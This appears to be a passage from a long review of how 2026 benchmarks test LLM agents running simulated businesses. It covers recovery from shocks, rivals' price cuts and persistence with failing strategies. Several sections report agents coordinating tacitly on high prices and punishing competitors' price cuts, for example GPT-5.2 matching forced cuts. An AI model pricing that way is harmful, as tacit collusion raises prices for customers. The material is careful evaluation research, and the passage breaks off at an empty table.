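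In one run, Opus 4.5 also called its first loss an anomaly and wrote that "one data point doesn't warrant abandoning a 21-win streak". This was defensible. Someone who knew only about the 21 straight wins would expect a loss about one time in 23. With the 5% starting probability of a shock from the detection example, and assuming that the old offer always loses after a shock, one loss raises that probability to about 55%. A second loss in a row raises it to about 94%. Opus 4.5 considered a change in preferences only after its third loss. By then it had little reason to wait, because a losing offer costs nothing in Bazaar and an experiment risks at most the profit on one sale.

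GPT-5.3 experimented, but too narrowly. In five different seeds, it kept switching between single-feature products for one customer. It never tried the best product after the swap, which had A and C at level 3 and B at level 1. With the standard value curves, it could have sold this product for $85 at a profit of about $5, even with its rivals at their lowest prices. Its strategy notes did mention combinations, and one of them lists this customer among the "stable bundle buyers".

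### Did the agents notice the change?

Ahmed and colleagues conclude from such notes that models notice losses within a few rounds, and that the bottleneck is revision, not detection. But noticing a loss takes no skill, because the harness reports every loss to the agent. Working out that the customer's preferences have changed is harder. Sonnet never did, so it failed to detect the change itself. The researchers' conclusion better fits GPT-5.3, which searched narrowly, and Opus 4.5, whose suspicion was correct but late.

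A few excerpts also can't show how common each failure was. The researchers call their analysis of reasoning qualitative and don't count how many customer losses followed each pattern. A direct test would be to tell some agents exactly which preferences had swapped, as Singh and colleagues did with changes in software, and see whether those agents recovered.

An agent's actions may also differ from what it writes. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Grok 4.1 had dropped all but eight customers from its strategy by round 40 of one run, and offered the others only the most basic product at cost. They describe this as consistent across seeds. But dropping 16 customers for the rest of a single run would produce more than 500 such offers, and they count only 484 in all of Grok's runs. Grok must have kept making real offers to many customers it no longer mentioned in its notes.

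Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a similar gap in October. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price, and watched how its rival responded. Several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of them retaliated. GPT-5.2 wrote about them in 46% of its responses and did respond to the cuts. Tran and Yu therefore treat stated intentions as hypotheses to test.

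The evidence is mixed on whether rigid notes cause poor recovery. The two models that recovered best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1, wrote short strategies, averaging 534 and 236 characters, while those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 averaged over 1,700. But in round 30, Gemini also wrote a plan to keep its exact products and prices for the 23 customers it was winning and experiment only with the one it was losing.

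That condition may matter more than the length. An agent that keeps whatever is winning and experiments with whatever is losing will start to experiment with a customer whose preferences have changed after the first loss. Opus 4.6's instruction had no exception for losses. Still, Opus 4.6 recovered better than GPT-5.3, whose notes were much less rigid.

The two further experiments don't settle it either. In one, most customers were easier for the specialists to serve, and Gemini earned $297 while Opus 4.6 earned $202. The researchers attribute this gap to Opus locking in its choices early. In the other, all the customers wanted combinations, and the researchers had expected locking in early to help Opus. But Opus earned less than Gemini again, $3,916 to $4,160. Each experiment had only three seeds.

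Branching a saved run just before a swap could isolate the effect of the notes. Both branches would keep the customer's earlier wins, but only one would keep the instruction to change nothing.

### Customers, rivals and newer models

The customers are synthetic, and Ahmed and colleagues advise using the dollar amounts to compare models, not to forecast results for real shops. They also note that rule-based rivals are no substitute for a market with several language models. In one way, these rivals make adaptation easier because they never change their products. If the B specialist suddenly starts winning a customer, the agent has a strong clue about what that customer now wants. The swap is also a single large shock, so an agent that handles it well might still miss a customer whose taste for A fades slowly over 40 rounds.

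All the models have since been superseded, and no results for their successors seem to have been published. Newer models don't necessarily do better. At its default setting, Opus 4.7 earned 10% of the oracle's profit, compared with 29.5% for Opus 4.6 and 18.1% for Opus 4.5.

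## What do simulations of whole businesses show?

In the pricing test, an agent chooses a product and a price for each customer and learns the result at once. Managers of real firms also have to raise money, obtain permits and order stock before they know the demand, and they may not learn for months whether a decision was right. Five simulations from 2026 include more of this work, and in all five, language models had difficulty running a whole firm. How well the models adapted to change is much less clear, because the final result of a long run also depends on many other things.

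Two of the five appeared in March. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, agents manage the finances of the lending company mentioned earlier. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) uses Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise about investing in new technology. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a different benchmark from CEO Arena, appeared in June and has agents run a software startup. *Business Arena* appeared in August and simulates a shop that sells goods across borders. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) appeared in October and simulates an online retailer whose chief executive and department heads are separate agents.

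| Simulation | Length | Main changes | Models | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* | 132 months | Economic cycles | 11 | Nominally 5 per model |
| Allen and McDonald | 8 periods | A new technology emerges | 34 | Hundreds in all |
| Chen and colleagues | 500 days | Customers' tastes drift, a competitor improves | 16 | 3 per model |
| *Business Arena* | 30 days | Tariffs, demand, supplier costs, rivals' prices | 15 | 10 per model |
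| Zeng and colleagues | 8 weeks | Ten separate problems | 1 | 2 per problem |

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in every row.

### Preparing is different from adapting

The lending company starts with $15 million. Each month the agent may ask investors or lenders for money, close the books to get accurate accounts, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, and the run ends in bankruptcy as soon as cash falls below zero. The economy follows a fixed path that the agent can't see in advance.

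*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* reports a main survival rate of 16%, which matches 8 survivors in 50 runs by the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Gemini's 50% survival rate can't come from five runs, and its other figures fit one survivor in two.) Most failures came between months 40 and 60, which the paper attributes to worsening conditions. Two finance professionals played the same simulation, and both survived. They built up their cash in the first 20 months, to a peak of more than $150 million.

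The paper describes this as anticipating the downturn, but the two people would have held the same reserve if no downturn had followed. The reserve was therefore preparation, meaning a decision that is made before a shock and leaves the firm less vulnerable to it, rather than a response to the downturn.

In the worked market, preparation can completely hide a failure to adapt. Suppose the owner withdraws all profits until the shock in month 7, leaving the stayer with only its reserve of 1,500 and the adapter with only its reserve of 100. Both lose 200 in month 7, which bankrupts the adapter before it can change anything. The stayer keeps losing 200 a month and still ends the year with 300. If both had started month 7 with 1,500, the adapter would have finished with 4,425.

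A tester can separate the two by giving every agent the same reserve just before the shock. An agent might also build its reserve in response to a warning, such as rising interest rates. The tester could detect this by running the same months without the warning.

The lending company's score also rewards fundraising in another way. The score is five times the last year's revenue, plus cash, minus a small charge for each use of a tool. It doesn't subtract anything for shares sold, so a firm that sells $100 million of shares and keeps the money scores $100 million more. The two professionals scored $152 million on average. They had raised $131 million by selling shares and ended with $137 million in cash.

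It is also unclear how many companies failed because of the downturn. Llama-3.3-70B never raised any money, and its five companies survived for only 38 months on average, although their cash first rose to about $39 million. So the company can run out of money before month 40 if nobody intervenes. The economic data run from January 2015 to December 2025, which makes months 40 to 60 roughly mid-2018 to the end of 2019, before the pandemic. A control run in which the earlier conditions continued would show how many failures the change caused.

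Back Bay Battery also rewards preparation. The company initially earns about 80% of its revenue from an established technology and 20% from a new one, and the player divides a research budget between them. Allen and McDonald masked identifying terms so that models couldn't recall the exercise, and compared the models with past results from 249 MBA students. The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, according to the project's web page, *BBB Benchmark*. Each measure is rescaled from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

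OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and several other models from late 2024 and early 2025 also beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released later in 2025, scored below it, partly because they favoured the established technology. Allen and McDonald see this as a weakness in handling strategic uncertainty.

But these later models also tended to earn high total profits, so a tester who scored only profit would probably have rated them much better. A low score also doesn't show that they failed to detect a change, because they may have prioritized present profit over future growth. A model that always favours new products would look farsighted in this simulation, but a version in which the new technology fails would reveal that bias.

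Masking can't hide the exercise's storyline either. Business schools routinely teach cases of companies that cling to an old technology, and the models' training data will have included some. But the later models did the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from those cases, so recalling it probably didn't raise their scores.

### General competence

In *Business Arena*, the agent starts with $80,000 and buys goods from suppliers to sell in several countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with the most on average, $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5 with the least, $20,856. The agent lost money in 51% of runs. The researchers also ran scripted strategies to find out how much each skill is worth. Here are some of the average results over ten seeds:

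| Skill | Handled well | Mistake | Result of the mistake | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pricing | $144,069 | Charge close to purchase cost | $35,697 | $108,372 |
| Demand events | $115,791 | Ignore them | $91,883 | $23,908 |
| Unexpected incidents | $106,693 | Ignore them | $103,106 | $3,587 |
| Unexpected incidents | $106,693 | Chase misleading signals | $74,264 | $32,429 |

In this simulation, ordinary pricing skill matters far more than the response to unexpected incidents, which include sudden changes to products, suppliers and shipping routes. Ignoring every incident costs an agent only about 3% of its final wealth, while acting on the wrong signals costs about 30%. An agent would lose more by ignoring changes in demand than by ignoring these incidents.

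A loss of $3,587 is also too small to detect in the models' results. Even GPT-5.5, which had the steadiest results of the 15 models, had a standard deviation of $18,816 between runs. If two versions of it differed only in whether they responded to incidents, the standard error of the difference would be about $8,400 with ten runs of each. A tester would need about 220 runs of each version for a gap of $3,587 to reach two standard errors.

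Checking the market more often didn't guarantee more wealth either. The researchers measured how often each agent refreshed information that could change, such as tariffs and news of events. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final wealth with a score of 10%, while GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 87%.

The startup simulation shows even more clearly that a business can succeed with little adaptation. The agent begins with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 days, customers' price sensitivity and quality expectations drift, the economy moves in cycles, and a competitor's improvements repeatedly raise the quality that customers expect. Chen and colleagues also tested a simple rule with fixed prices and fixed spending on product development and advertising. The rule adjusts computing capacity and support spending to the number of customers, and stops optional spending if cash runs low. It ended with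 $15.8 million, more than any of the 16 models reached in any run. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached $12.6 million in its best run.

The comparison flatters the rule. The researchers chose it from 24 versions that they had tried on the same seed, and it knew the most effective advertising channel for its customers, which the models had to discover. Still, it shows that a firm can do very well in this changing market without revising its prices or product plans. Its constant spending on development prepares it for the competitor's next improvement, whether or not one comes. (A simple rule also beat some of the models in MerchantBench.)

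The size of the competitor's improvements depends partly on the agent. Each is at least a random 20% to 50% of the agent's general quality gains that the competitor hasn't yet matched. An agent with 10 points of unmatched gains faces a jump of at least 2 to 5 points, while one that has improved nothing faces only the scheduled jump. This is realistic, but better firms can face larger shocks, so the fall in profit afterwards isn't comparable between models.

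Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the competitor, which made the task much easier. This test resembles a no-shock control, but it measures the harm the competitor does. Even an agent that responded perfectly would suffer some of that harm, just as a perfect agent in the worked market loses 61% of its profit.

### Bankruptcy and luck

Bankruptcy can turn a small difference between two runs into a large one. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one of its three runs of the startup simulation with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Chen and colleagues rank each model by its best run, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol second. If the bankrupt runs count as zero, its average is $3.8 million.

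Ranking models by the best of three runs favours erratic ones. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the more erratic of two models with the same mean will usually rank higher. Responses to later market changes also come only from firms that have not already gone bankrupt.

A firm can even finish rich after it has stopped doing business. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol built large customer bases, then lost every customer before the end but kept their cash. One can't tell from final cash whether they sensibly closed down as customers grew more demanding, or served their customers badly and were lucky to have saved enough first.

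With few runs, even large differences in survival may be due to chance. Qwen3.5-9B saved the lending company in four of five runs, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B saved it in one of five. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* cites this as evidence that a model's size doesn't predict success. But if both models were equally likely to save the company, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

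Averaging many runs doesn't remove luck that all the runs share. In *Business Arena*, 35% of the variation in final wealth was between runs of the same model, and averaging ten runs removes most of that. But all 150 runs took place in the same simulated world. If that world's tariffs hit goods sent to the United States, a model that tends to sell in Brazil will look resilient every time, even if it never checks a tariff.

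### Tracing single decisions

Business Arena also traces gains and losses to the decisions that produced them. Its main example of a shock compares two models after the same tariff change. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new tariff, added it to its prices for the affected route and paused sales to the United States. It later resumed them on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff, and the order linked to this decision earned $2,136.48. MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country and left shipping and tariffs out of its minimum price. It reopened the route without looking up the new tariff, and the linked order lost $34.15.

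The trace is much more informative than final wealth because it shows what each agent checked and what it did next. But it explains very little of the gap between the two models. Gemini's average final wealth was about $105,000 higher than MiniMax's, and the difference between the two orders is only 2% of that. MiniMax paid an average of $51,750 in fines for trading without permits, about half of the gap.

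MiniMax's policy of charging one price in every country was already poor before the tariff change, because shipping costs and tariffs differ between countries, so the change did not cause all of its mistakes. In one run, MiniMax priced 98 of 142 orders below their full cost. To find out what the tariff change added, the researchers would have to continue running the same shop without it.

The example is also selective. In another trace, the same Gemini model that had handled the tariff well underestimated the cost of delivering a different product and lost 37% on the order, so a different choice of orders could make it look careless. *Business Arena* doesn't report how often agents handled the tariff change in each way across the 150 runs. A count of the runs in which the agent looked up the new tariff before its next sale would be better evidence than the two orders.

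*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* examines two failed runs, and the traces again show differences that the score does not. GPT-5.4 identified in its first month that growth could drain the company's cash, but then relied on an optimistic forecast and later stopped checking the accounts. In month 58 it wrote "Cash is healthy at $6.3M", but that was the previous month's figure, and only $0.55 million was left. The harness erases the conversation every month, so the agent could get the balance only from its notes or a tool, and it used no tools that month.

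Qwen3.5-397B made 45 cash forecasts based on its own assumptions about growth but never opened the company's financial records. It requested funding in month 33, when it had $261,000 left and new money could take six months to arrive. Its company and GPT-5.4's both went bankrupt and scored zero. A reminder to check the balance might have helped GPT-5.4 but would have done little for Qwen. Both companies were nearly out of cash by month 34, before the period to which the paper attributes most failures.

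The examples from the startup simulation are more biased, because they come mostly from each model's best run. In those runs, Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the simulation, while Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting spending and waiting. Chen and colleagues associate the revisions with success. If Fable 5 revised its strategy just as often in the run that ended in bankruptcy, the revisions would explain much less of its success.

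### Scoring the response instead of the profit

Zeng and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties by scoring what the firm does. They gave their online retailer ten problems, such as a supplier of defective goods, a shortage of one part and a 40% fall in demand. All the agents in the firm were based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran each problem twice, for eight weeks each time, which they considered too short for a correct repair to pay for itself.

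The researchers wrote down in advance the action each problem required. They counted a problem as answered if an agent proposed that action and the chief executive, also an agent, accepted it. The firm answered the problem in 11 of 20 runs and did part of what was needed in another four.

The correct response to the fall in demand is to do nothing, because demand will recover by itself. Both of these runs count as answered, since the firm left its prices and advertising budgets alone. But it did so because its agents were deadlocked, and a deadlocked firm would pass this problem every time. Excluding these two runs, the firm answered 9 of 18.

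When rivals drove up the cost of advertising, the firm was supposed to defend its position and keep its budget. It did this in one run but cut the budget in the other. No message in either run mentioned competitors, so the firm may have kept its budget by luck, without knowing why it should.

The scoring may be too strict elsewhere. For the defective supplier, the researchers list holding stock, auditing the supplier and replacing it as possible responses. The firm audited the supplier and held stock, but both runs count as unanswered because it never replaced it. With two runs per problem and one model, scoring changes like these matter more than the difference between 11 and 10 or 12.

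The experiment mainly tests whether the agents can diagnose a problem and get the right department to act, which isn't quite adaptation. Each problem is part of the firm's starting conditions, so the agents have no successful strategy of their own to abandon.

### What small tests leave out

Real decisions often have longer effects than those in the worked market, where the firm can correct a bad price next month and lose nothing further. Before testing their agents, Zeng and colleagues checked their simulated market by starting pairs of worlds from the same saved state and changing one thing in one world of each pair. When a product was out of stock for two weeks, 59% of the lost sales came after it was available again, because lower recent sales had pushed it down the search results. In week 26, its sales were still 36% below those in the unchanged world.

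The same mechanism can keep sales higher long after a price cut ends. Zeng and colleagues lowered prices by 20% for four weeks, and nearly half of the extra sales came after prices had returned to normal. An agent's decision to cut its price after demand falls might therefore look like a mistake for a month before it proves correct. Letting stock run out can save money at first but prove to be a mistake later.

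Investment causes a similar delay. In Claude Fable 5's best startup run, the firm's balance fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent spent on customers and product development. It then grew to $12.6 million. A test that stopped on day 30 would have ranked this run below a firm that had kept its money.

*Business Arena* suggests that delayed effects can mislead a tester who judges a simulated shop too early. The researchers repeatedly copied a shop run by Qwen 3.8 Max Preview, ran the copies separately and kept the two best. The final shop was worth $93,111 when they chose the best copies every day and $108,878 when they chose every five days, with the same total amount of simulated time. This is a single comparison.

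Large simulations also contain failures that can't occur when one agent sets one price. In the online retailer, six products were off sale because the system listed them as out of stock, though they were in the warehouse. The supply agent noticed this in the first week but couldn't put them back on sale. It wrote to the demand agent, which had the same data but was working on something else, and the products went back on sale that week. The firm was also advertising 15 products that had sold out. It paused all 15 advertisements in one run and none in the other, where the agent asked to pause them ignored the request.

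Both *Business Arena* and the online retailer simulation let a tester save a firm and restart it from that point, so the tester can isolate the response to a shock while keeping these effects. For the tariff change, the tester would save each agent's shop the day before, continue it both with and without the new tariff, and compare the results.

The tester has to choose whether every model takes over the same saved shop or continues its own. With the same shop, all the models start with equal cash and stock, but each inherits a strategy it didn't choose and may drop easily. If each model continues its own shop, the test shows whether it will change a strategy it has already been following, but some models will face the tariff with full warehouses and others with very little cash or stock.

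## How is the response to a competitor's move tested?

A competitor that cuts its price may change it again after seeing how the shop responds, whereas a new tariff stays the same whatever the shop does. The shop's best response therefore depends on what the competitor will do next, and a tester who doesn't know the competitor's next move can't say which price would have been right.

### A market with two firms

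Give the firm in the worked market a rival that also has a unit cost of 20, and suppose that both firms can make exactly as many units as they sell. Each firm's monthly demand is

70 − own price + ½ × rival's price.

If the rival charges 60, demand is 100 minus the firm's own price, as in the original market, and the firm should charge 60. If the rival cuts its price to 40, demand becomes 90 minus the price, and the firm should charge 55. The price that earns the most this month, given the rival's price, is called the best response. Here it is

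best response = 45 + ¼ × rival's price.

When both firms charge 60, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. This is the Nash price, the usual benchmark for competition, and it earns each firm 1,600. A single owner of both firms would charge 80, the monopoly price, and earn 1,800 from each. But if both firms charge 80, either can earn more that month by undercutting the other. If one drops to 65, it earns 2,025 and its rival earns 1,350.

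An agent that takes this opportunity can end up worse off. If the rival responds and both prices fall to 60, the agent earns 200 a month less than before, which cancels its one-off gain of 225 in just over a month. An oracle calculated with the rival's price fixed at 80 would show earnings of 2,025 every month, which no real agent could earn for long.

Suppose the rival has cut its price to 40. If it will keep that price whatever the firm does, the firm should charge 55, for a profit of 1,225 a month. But if the rival copies whatever the firm charged the month before, the firm should raise its price to 80. It earns only 600 in the first month, but 1,800 a month once the rival has followed. At 55, it would earn about 1,488 a month after the rival followed, so the higher price makes up for the lower first-month profit within two more months. If demand had instead fallen to 90 minus the price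 for ordinary reasons, 55 would be the best price.

### Forcing a price cut

A forced-deviation test measures such reactions by forcing one firm to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did in copied markets. The cut lasts one period, and the tester compares the other firm's next price with its price in the undisturbed market. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has a response of 1 per unit of the cut, while a rival that stays at 1.81 has a response of 0.

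A firm that lowers its price after a competitor's cut may be making its best response rather than punishing the competitor. In the worked market, a firm that only ever makes its best response lowers its price by 0.25 for every 1 the competitor cuts. In Tran and Yu's market, where a unit costs 1, the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925, such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for every 1 cut. Tran and Yu count a reaction as punishment only if it is clearly stronger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it.

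Q-learning programs served as a check that the test can detect punishment, because earlier research had found that they punish price cuts. A Q-learning program uses a table, not language, to estimate the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. Here, the situation is the two prices charged last period. The program tries prices, at first mostly at random, and corrects its estimates as the profits come in. These programs trained for 2.5 million periods.

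| Firm tested | Response per unit of the cut | Best responder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning program | 1.30 | 0.29–0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told that only current profit counts | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.37 |

GPT-5.2, which now has several successors, matched the full price cut on average across 24 forced cuts in eight sessions. When told that future profit didn't count, it responded much like a best responder, so the full match depended on giving weight to future profit. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of the eight sessions, so an agent can be ready to punish price cuts without ever raising prices.

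Tran and Yu were looking for responses larger than a best responder's, but smaller ones also matter in a test of adaptation. Mistral-7B hardly reacted, and gpt-oss-20b responded about half as much as a best responder would. Both may have underreacted, though the forced cut lasted only one period, so a firm that expected it to end had less reason to follow.

The experiment also forced firms to raise their prices. The Q-learning programs responded by cutting their own prices by 1.26 for each unit of the increase, although the best response would have been a small increase. So the programs punish any departure from the usual prices. A test that only forced price cuts would have made this behaviour look like a defence against undercutting.

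### Prices that move together

An easier test would skip the forced price cut and check whether one firm's price follows the other's in ordinary play. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier regression of this kind, in which a firm's price tended to be higher after its competitor's had been higher. Together with the agents' written plans, this result seemed to show that the agents feared retaliation and sometimes retaliated.

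Tran and Yu got the same pattern from agents with no reason to retaliate. They told gpt-oss-20b that only current profit counted, and its coefficient on the rival's previous price was 0.21, about twice what the original study had found for GPT-4. Firms that simply make their best response to a rival's price also follow each other. Prices can also move together when neither firm responds to the other. For example, two copies of the trimmer, each cutting its price by 3 a month regardless of the other's price, would have perfectly correlated prices.

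The opposite mistake is possible too. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit against scripted rivals, including one that copied the model's last price and another that kept undercutting it. When they then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every period and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. Their prices hardly varied, so a regression couldn't estimate how the models responded to price changes. But after a forced 10% cut, the model trained against the copier didn't react, and the cut was profitable. The model trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutter ended this way, but the comparison shows that firms with the same prices and profits can react to a competitor in completely different ways.

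### The same business among different rivals

A forced cut tests one reaction to one move. The tester can also change who the competitors are for a whole run. Zhang and colleagues did this in ERPBench, with 100 versions of their cereal business. In one setting, each model competed against five fixed rules, ranging from conservative to aggressive. In the other, all six models competed in the same market. These are the average final values of the companies, in millions:

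| Model | Against rules | Against other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 252 | 235 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 206 | 187 |
| GPT-5.5 | 186 | 195 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 181 | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 177 | 174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 169 | 264 |

Gemini went from the lowest average to the highest, a gain of 95 million (95% confidence interval: 79 to 110 million). The two settings had the same winner on only 21 of the 100 problems, hardly more than the 17 or so expected by chance. Each model played each problem only once per setting, so some of that disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. A second round against the same rules would have shown how often the winner changes from that variation alone. Gemini's average gain is much too large to be explained by it.

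Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemini is strongest as a "competitive responder". That may be true, but Gemini could also have gained while ignoring its competitors and charging the same prices in both settings, if the other models left it more customers than the rule-based competitors did. Comparing its prices on the same problem in the two settings would be a first step towards telling these explanations apart.

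*CEO Arena* uses nine line-ups of eight companies. In the first, a different model runs each company. In each of the others, a fixed rule replaces one model, while the other seven keep their companies and can adapt. Running each line-up with three seeds gives 27 markets and 216 company results. On average, the rule did better than five of the eight models.

GPT-6 Astra had the best average result, $117,000, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with $98,000. But Sol improved more on the rule's result in the same company, by $132,000 compared with Astra's $116,000. Replacing the rule with Astra raised the seven rivals' combined result by $350,000, while replacing it with Sol lowered it by $221,000. Sol won more orders, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by spending less, whereas Astra's rivals saved more than they lost. A model could therefore look less capable just because it competed against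 Sol.

The effects of one particular model on another are much less certain. *CEO Arena* treats 4 of the 56 possible effects as relatively stable because their average over five runs is larger than their standard deviation. But if none of the effects were real, and the results varied independently between runs and followed a normal distribution, about five would still be expected to meet this criterion by chance. One of the four is the effect of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Doubao Seed 1.8. In its records, Doubao follows DeepSeek's prices and sometimes discounts further. Doubao is plausibly reacting to its competitor, and forcing DeepSeek to cut its prices could test this.

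### How much depends on the set-up

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of market as Tran and Yu and changed one feature at a time. They ran each condition ten times, using agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" seller is instructed to give weight to future profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller Nash price |
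| --- | --- | --- |
| Two, both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two, only one patient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two, neither patient | 1.47 | 0% |
| Three, all patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Five, all patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that high prices break down with five sellers, but they compare every price with the Nash price for two sellers, 1.47. By the standard formula for this market, the Nash price for five sellers is about 1.31, so even the lowest of the five prices, 1.51, was about 15% above the competitive level. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three firms. It is also exactly twice the cost, the round number on which Tran and Yu's trained models settled, so it may reflect a bias toward round numbers as much as strategy.

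The model matters as well. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% more than the Nash price, but when instructed to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than the Nash price, barely above cost. Each condition had only five runs.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' prices can depend heavily on the harness. In the paper's main market, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so the Nash price is close to cost. Agents based on Gemini 3 Flash kept prices high when they saw every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each period. Prices fell almost to cost when the same model saw only a summary of its own results and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. The researchers changed these features separately in a second market. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the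 history roughly halved the price elevation there, while the form of the answer made little difference.

If the test harness lets an agent decide only every 50 periods, the agent can't respond to a competitor's one-period price cut while it lasts. Its response in a forced-deviation test would therefore be zero, however well it understands the market.

### What an unchanged price can mean

If the rival in the worked example cuts its price from 60 to 40 and the agent keeps charging 60, the agent may not have detected the cut. It may instead predict that the rival will return to 60 next month, making 60 the right price again. Or the two firms may be coordinating tacitly, keeping prices high without an agreement because each expects the other to respond to a cut.

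Tacit coordination is a likely explanation only if prices were above the Nash price before the cut. If both firms had been charging 80, expecting the cut to be temporary would not be enough to justify staying at 80. The best response to 80 is 65, so an agent that knew its demand and cared only about this month's profit would already have undercut its competitor.

The tester can check whether the agent noticed the rival's move by asking a copy of it what the rival charged last month. Using a copy keeps the question from influencing the real run. The tester should also check what the harness reports to the agent. In one run by Keppo and colleagues, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60 while the rival undercut it at 1.55. It could infer the rival's move only from its own sales, so its unchanged price is weak evidence of how it would respond to a price cut it could see.

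An agent that noticed the rival's price cut but hasn't responded because it expects the cut to end should respond if the cut continues. The tester can therefore impose cuts lasting one, three and six months and look for a delayed response. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their one-period cuts would miss such a response. In another branch, the rival could announce that the new price is permanent, and an agent that was only waiting should then respond at once.

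Tacit coordination depends on agents valuing future profit, so a tester can check for it by telling an agent that only current profit counts. Tran and Yu did this with GPT-5.2, rebuilding one of its high-price sessions with the same price history and notes. The model had matched a competitor's price cut in full, but under the new instruction it lowered its price by only 0.40 per unit of the cut, about what a best responder would do. Similarly, an agent that holds a price of 80 to avoid a price war should drop towards 65 under this instruction, while one that holds it out of habit should stay at 80.

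A model may also set high prices for reasons unrelated to its rival. Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which shouldn't affect strategy any more than counting in cents instead of dollars. Before the change, the average price set by Phi-4, a small model, was 85% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Afterward, Phi-4 charged slightly less than the Nash price, so its earlier prices can't have been a stable form of coordination.

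An agent that lets a rival undercut it repeatedly may have a good reason, even if this looks like perseveration. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent charged the maximum price of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival undercut it by one small step in a third of them, took all the customers each time and earned 66% of the profit. The agent still earned about a third of a monopolist's profit. It would have earned at most a twentieth of that profit if a price war had driven both firms down to the Nash price. In another run, a learning algorithm stayed just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. The agent gave up those prices only after about 200 periods.

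Whether the agent was right to wait depends on how the rival would have responded if the agent had cut its price sooner. A tester could force the agent to match the rival's price in a copy of the market and watch what the rival does. If the rival carries on as before, the agent was losing sales to avoid a price war that would not have happened. Bichler and colleagues leave such tests to later work.

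## Why do agents stay with a failing strategy?

An agent that lets a rival undercut it may be avoiding a price war. The one-firm market has no rival, yet an agent there may still be charging 60 months after demand has fallen to 70 minus the price, when it should charge 45. There are at least five possible reasons:

- It doesn't look. It never opens the sales report, or never tries another price.
- It doesn't notice. It reads that only 10 units sold and takes this for an ordinary bad month.
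- It explains the losses wrongly. It decides that three quarters of its customers have left and that the rest will still pay 60.
- It doesn't act on what it knows. It writes that 45 would be a better price, then charges 60 again.
- It feels bound by its earlier choice. It would charge 45 if it took over the firm today, but it chose 60 itself and sticks to it.

Waiting can also be the right decision, though not after months of selling 10 units instead of 40. The remedy depends on why the agent keeps its strategy. A clearer sales report might help an agent that doesn't notice the fall in sales, but it wouldn't help one that already knows the right price.

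### Agents that stop looking

Some older results show models settling on an option very early. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2, a family of small models from 2024, on 64 bandit problems with ten options and 50 turns each. The smallest version tried four of the ten options on average, and the two larger ones tried six or seven. They hardly tried anything new after the first ten turns. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model. When searching for the highest point of a landscape, it often found a moderately high point early and spent most of its remaining tries nearby.

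In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two partners did a job better. Over 30 runs, they tended to commit to one partner, often the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it to the end. These tests included no shocks, but an agent that no longer tries alternatives would also miss a shock that makes one of them the best.

Making agents look more doesn't necessarily help. In the October benchmark of Wang and colleagues, where a hidden rule changes partway through, agents can test cases of their own design before they make real decisions. They differ enormously in how much they do so, from 5 test cases per episode for Llama-3.1-8B to 113 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers ran seven of their eight models in two further versions. One required tests before every batch of decisions. The other left past cases in view, which the harness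 normally deletes. Here are the averages over the seven models:

| Version | Cases tested per episode | Recognition of the change (0–100) | Decision score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
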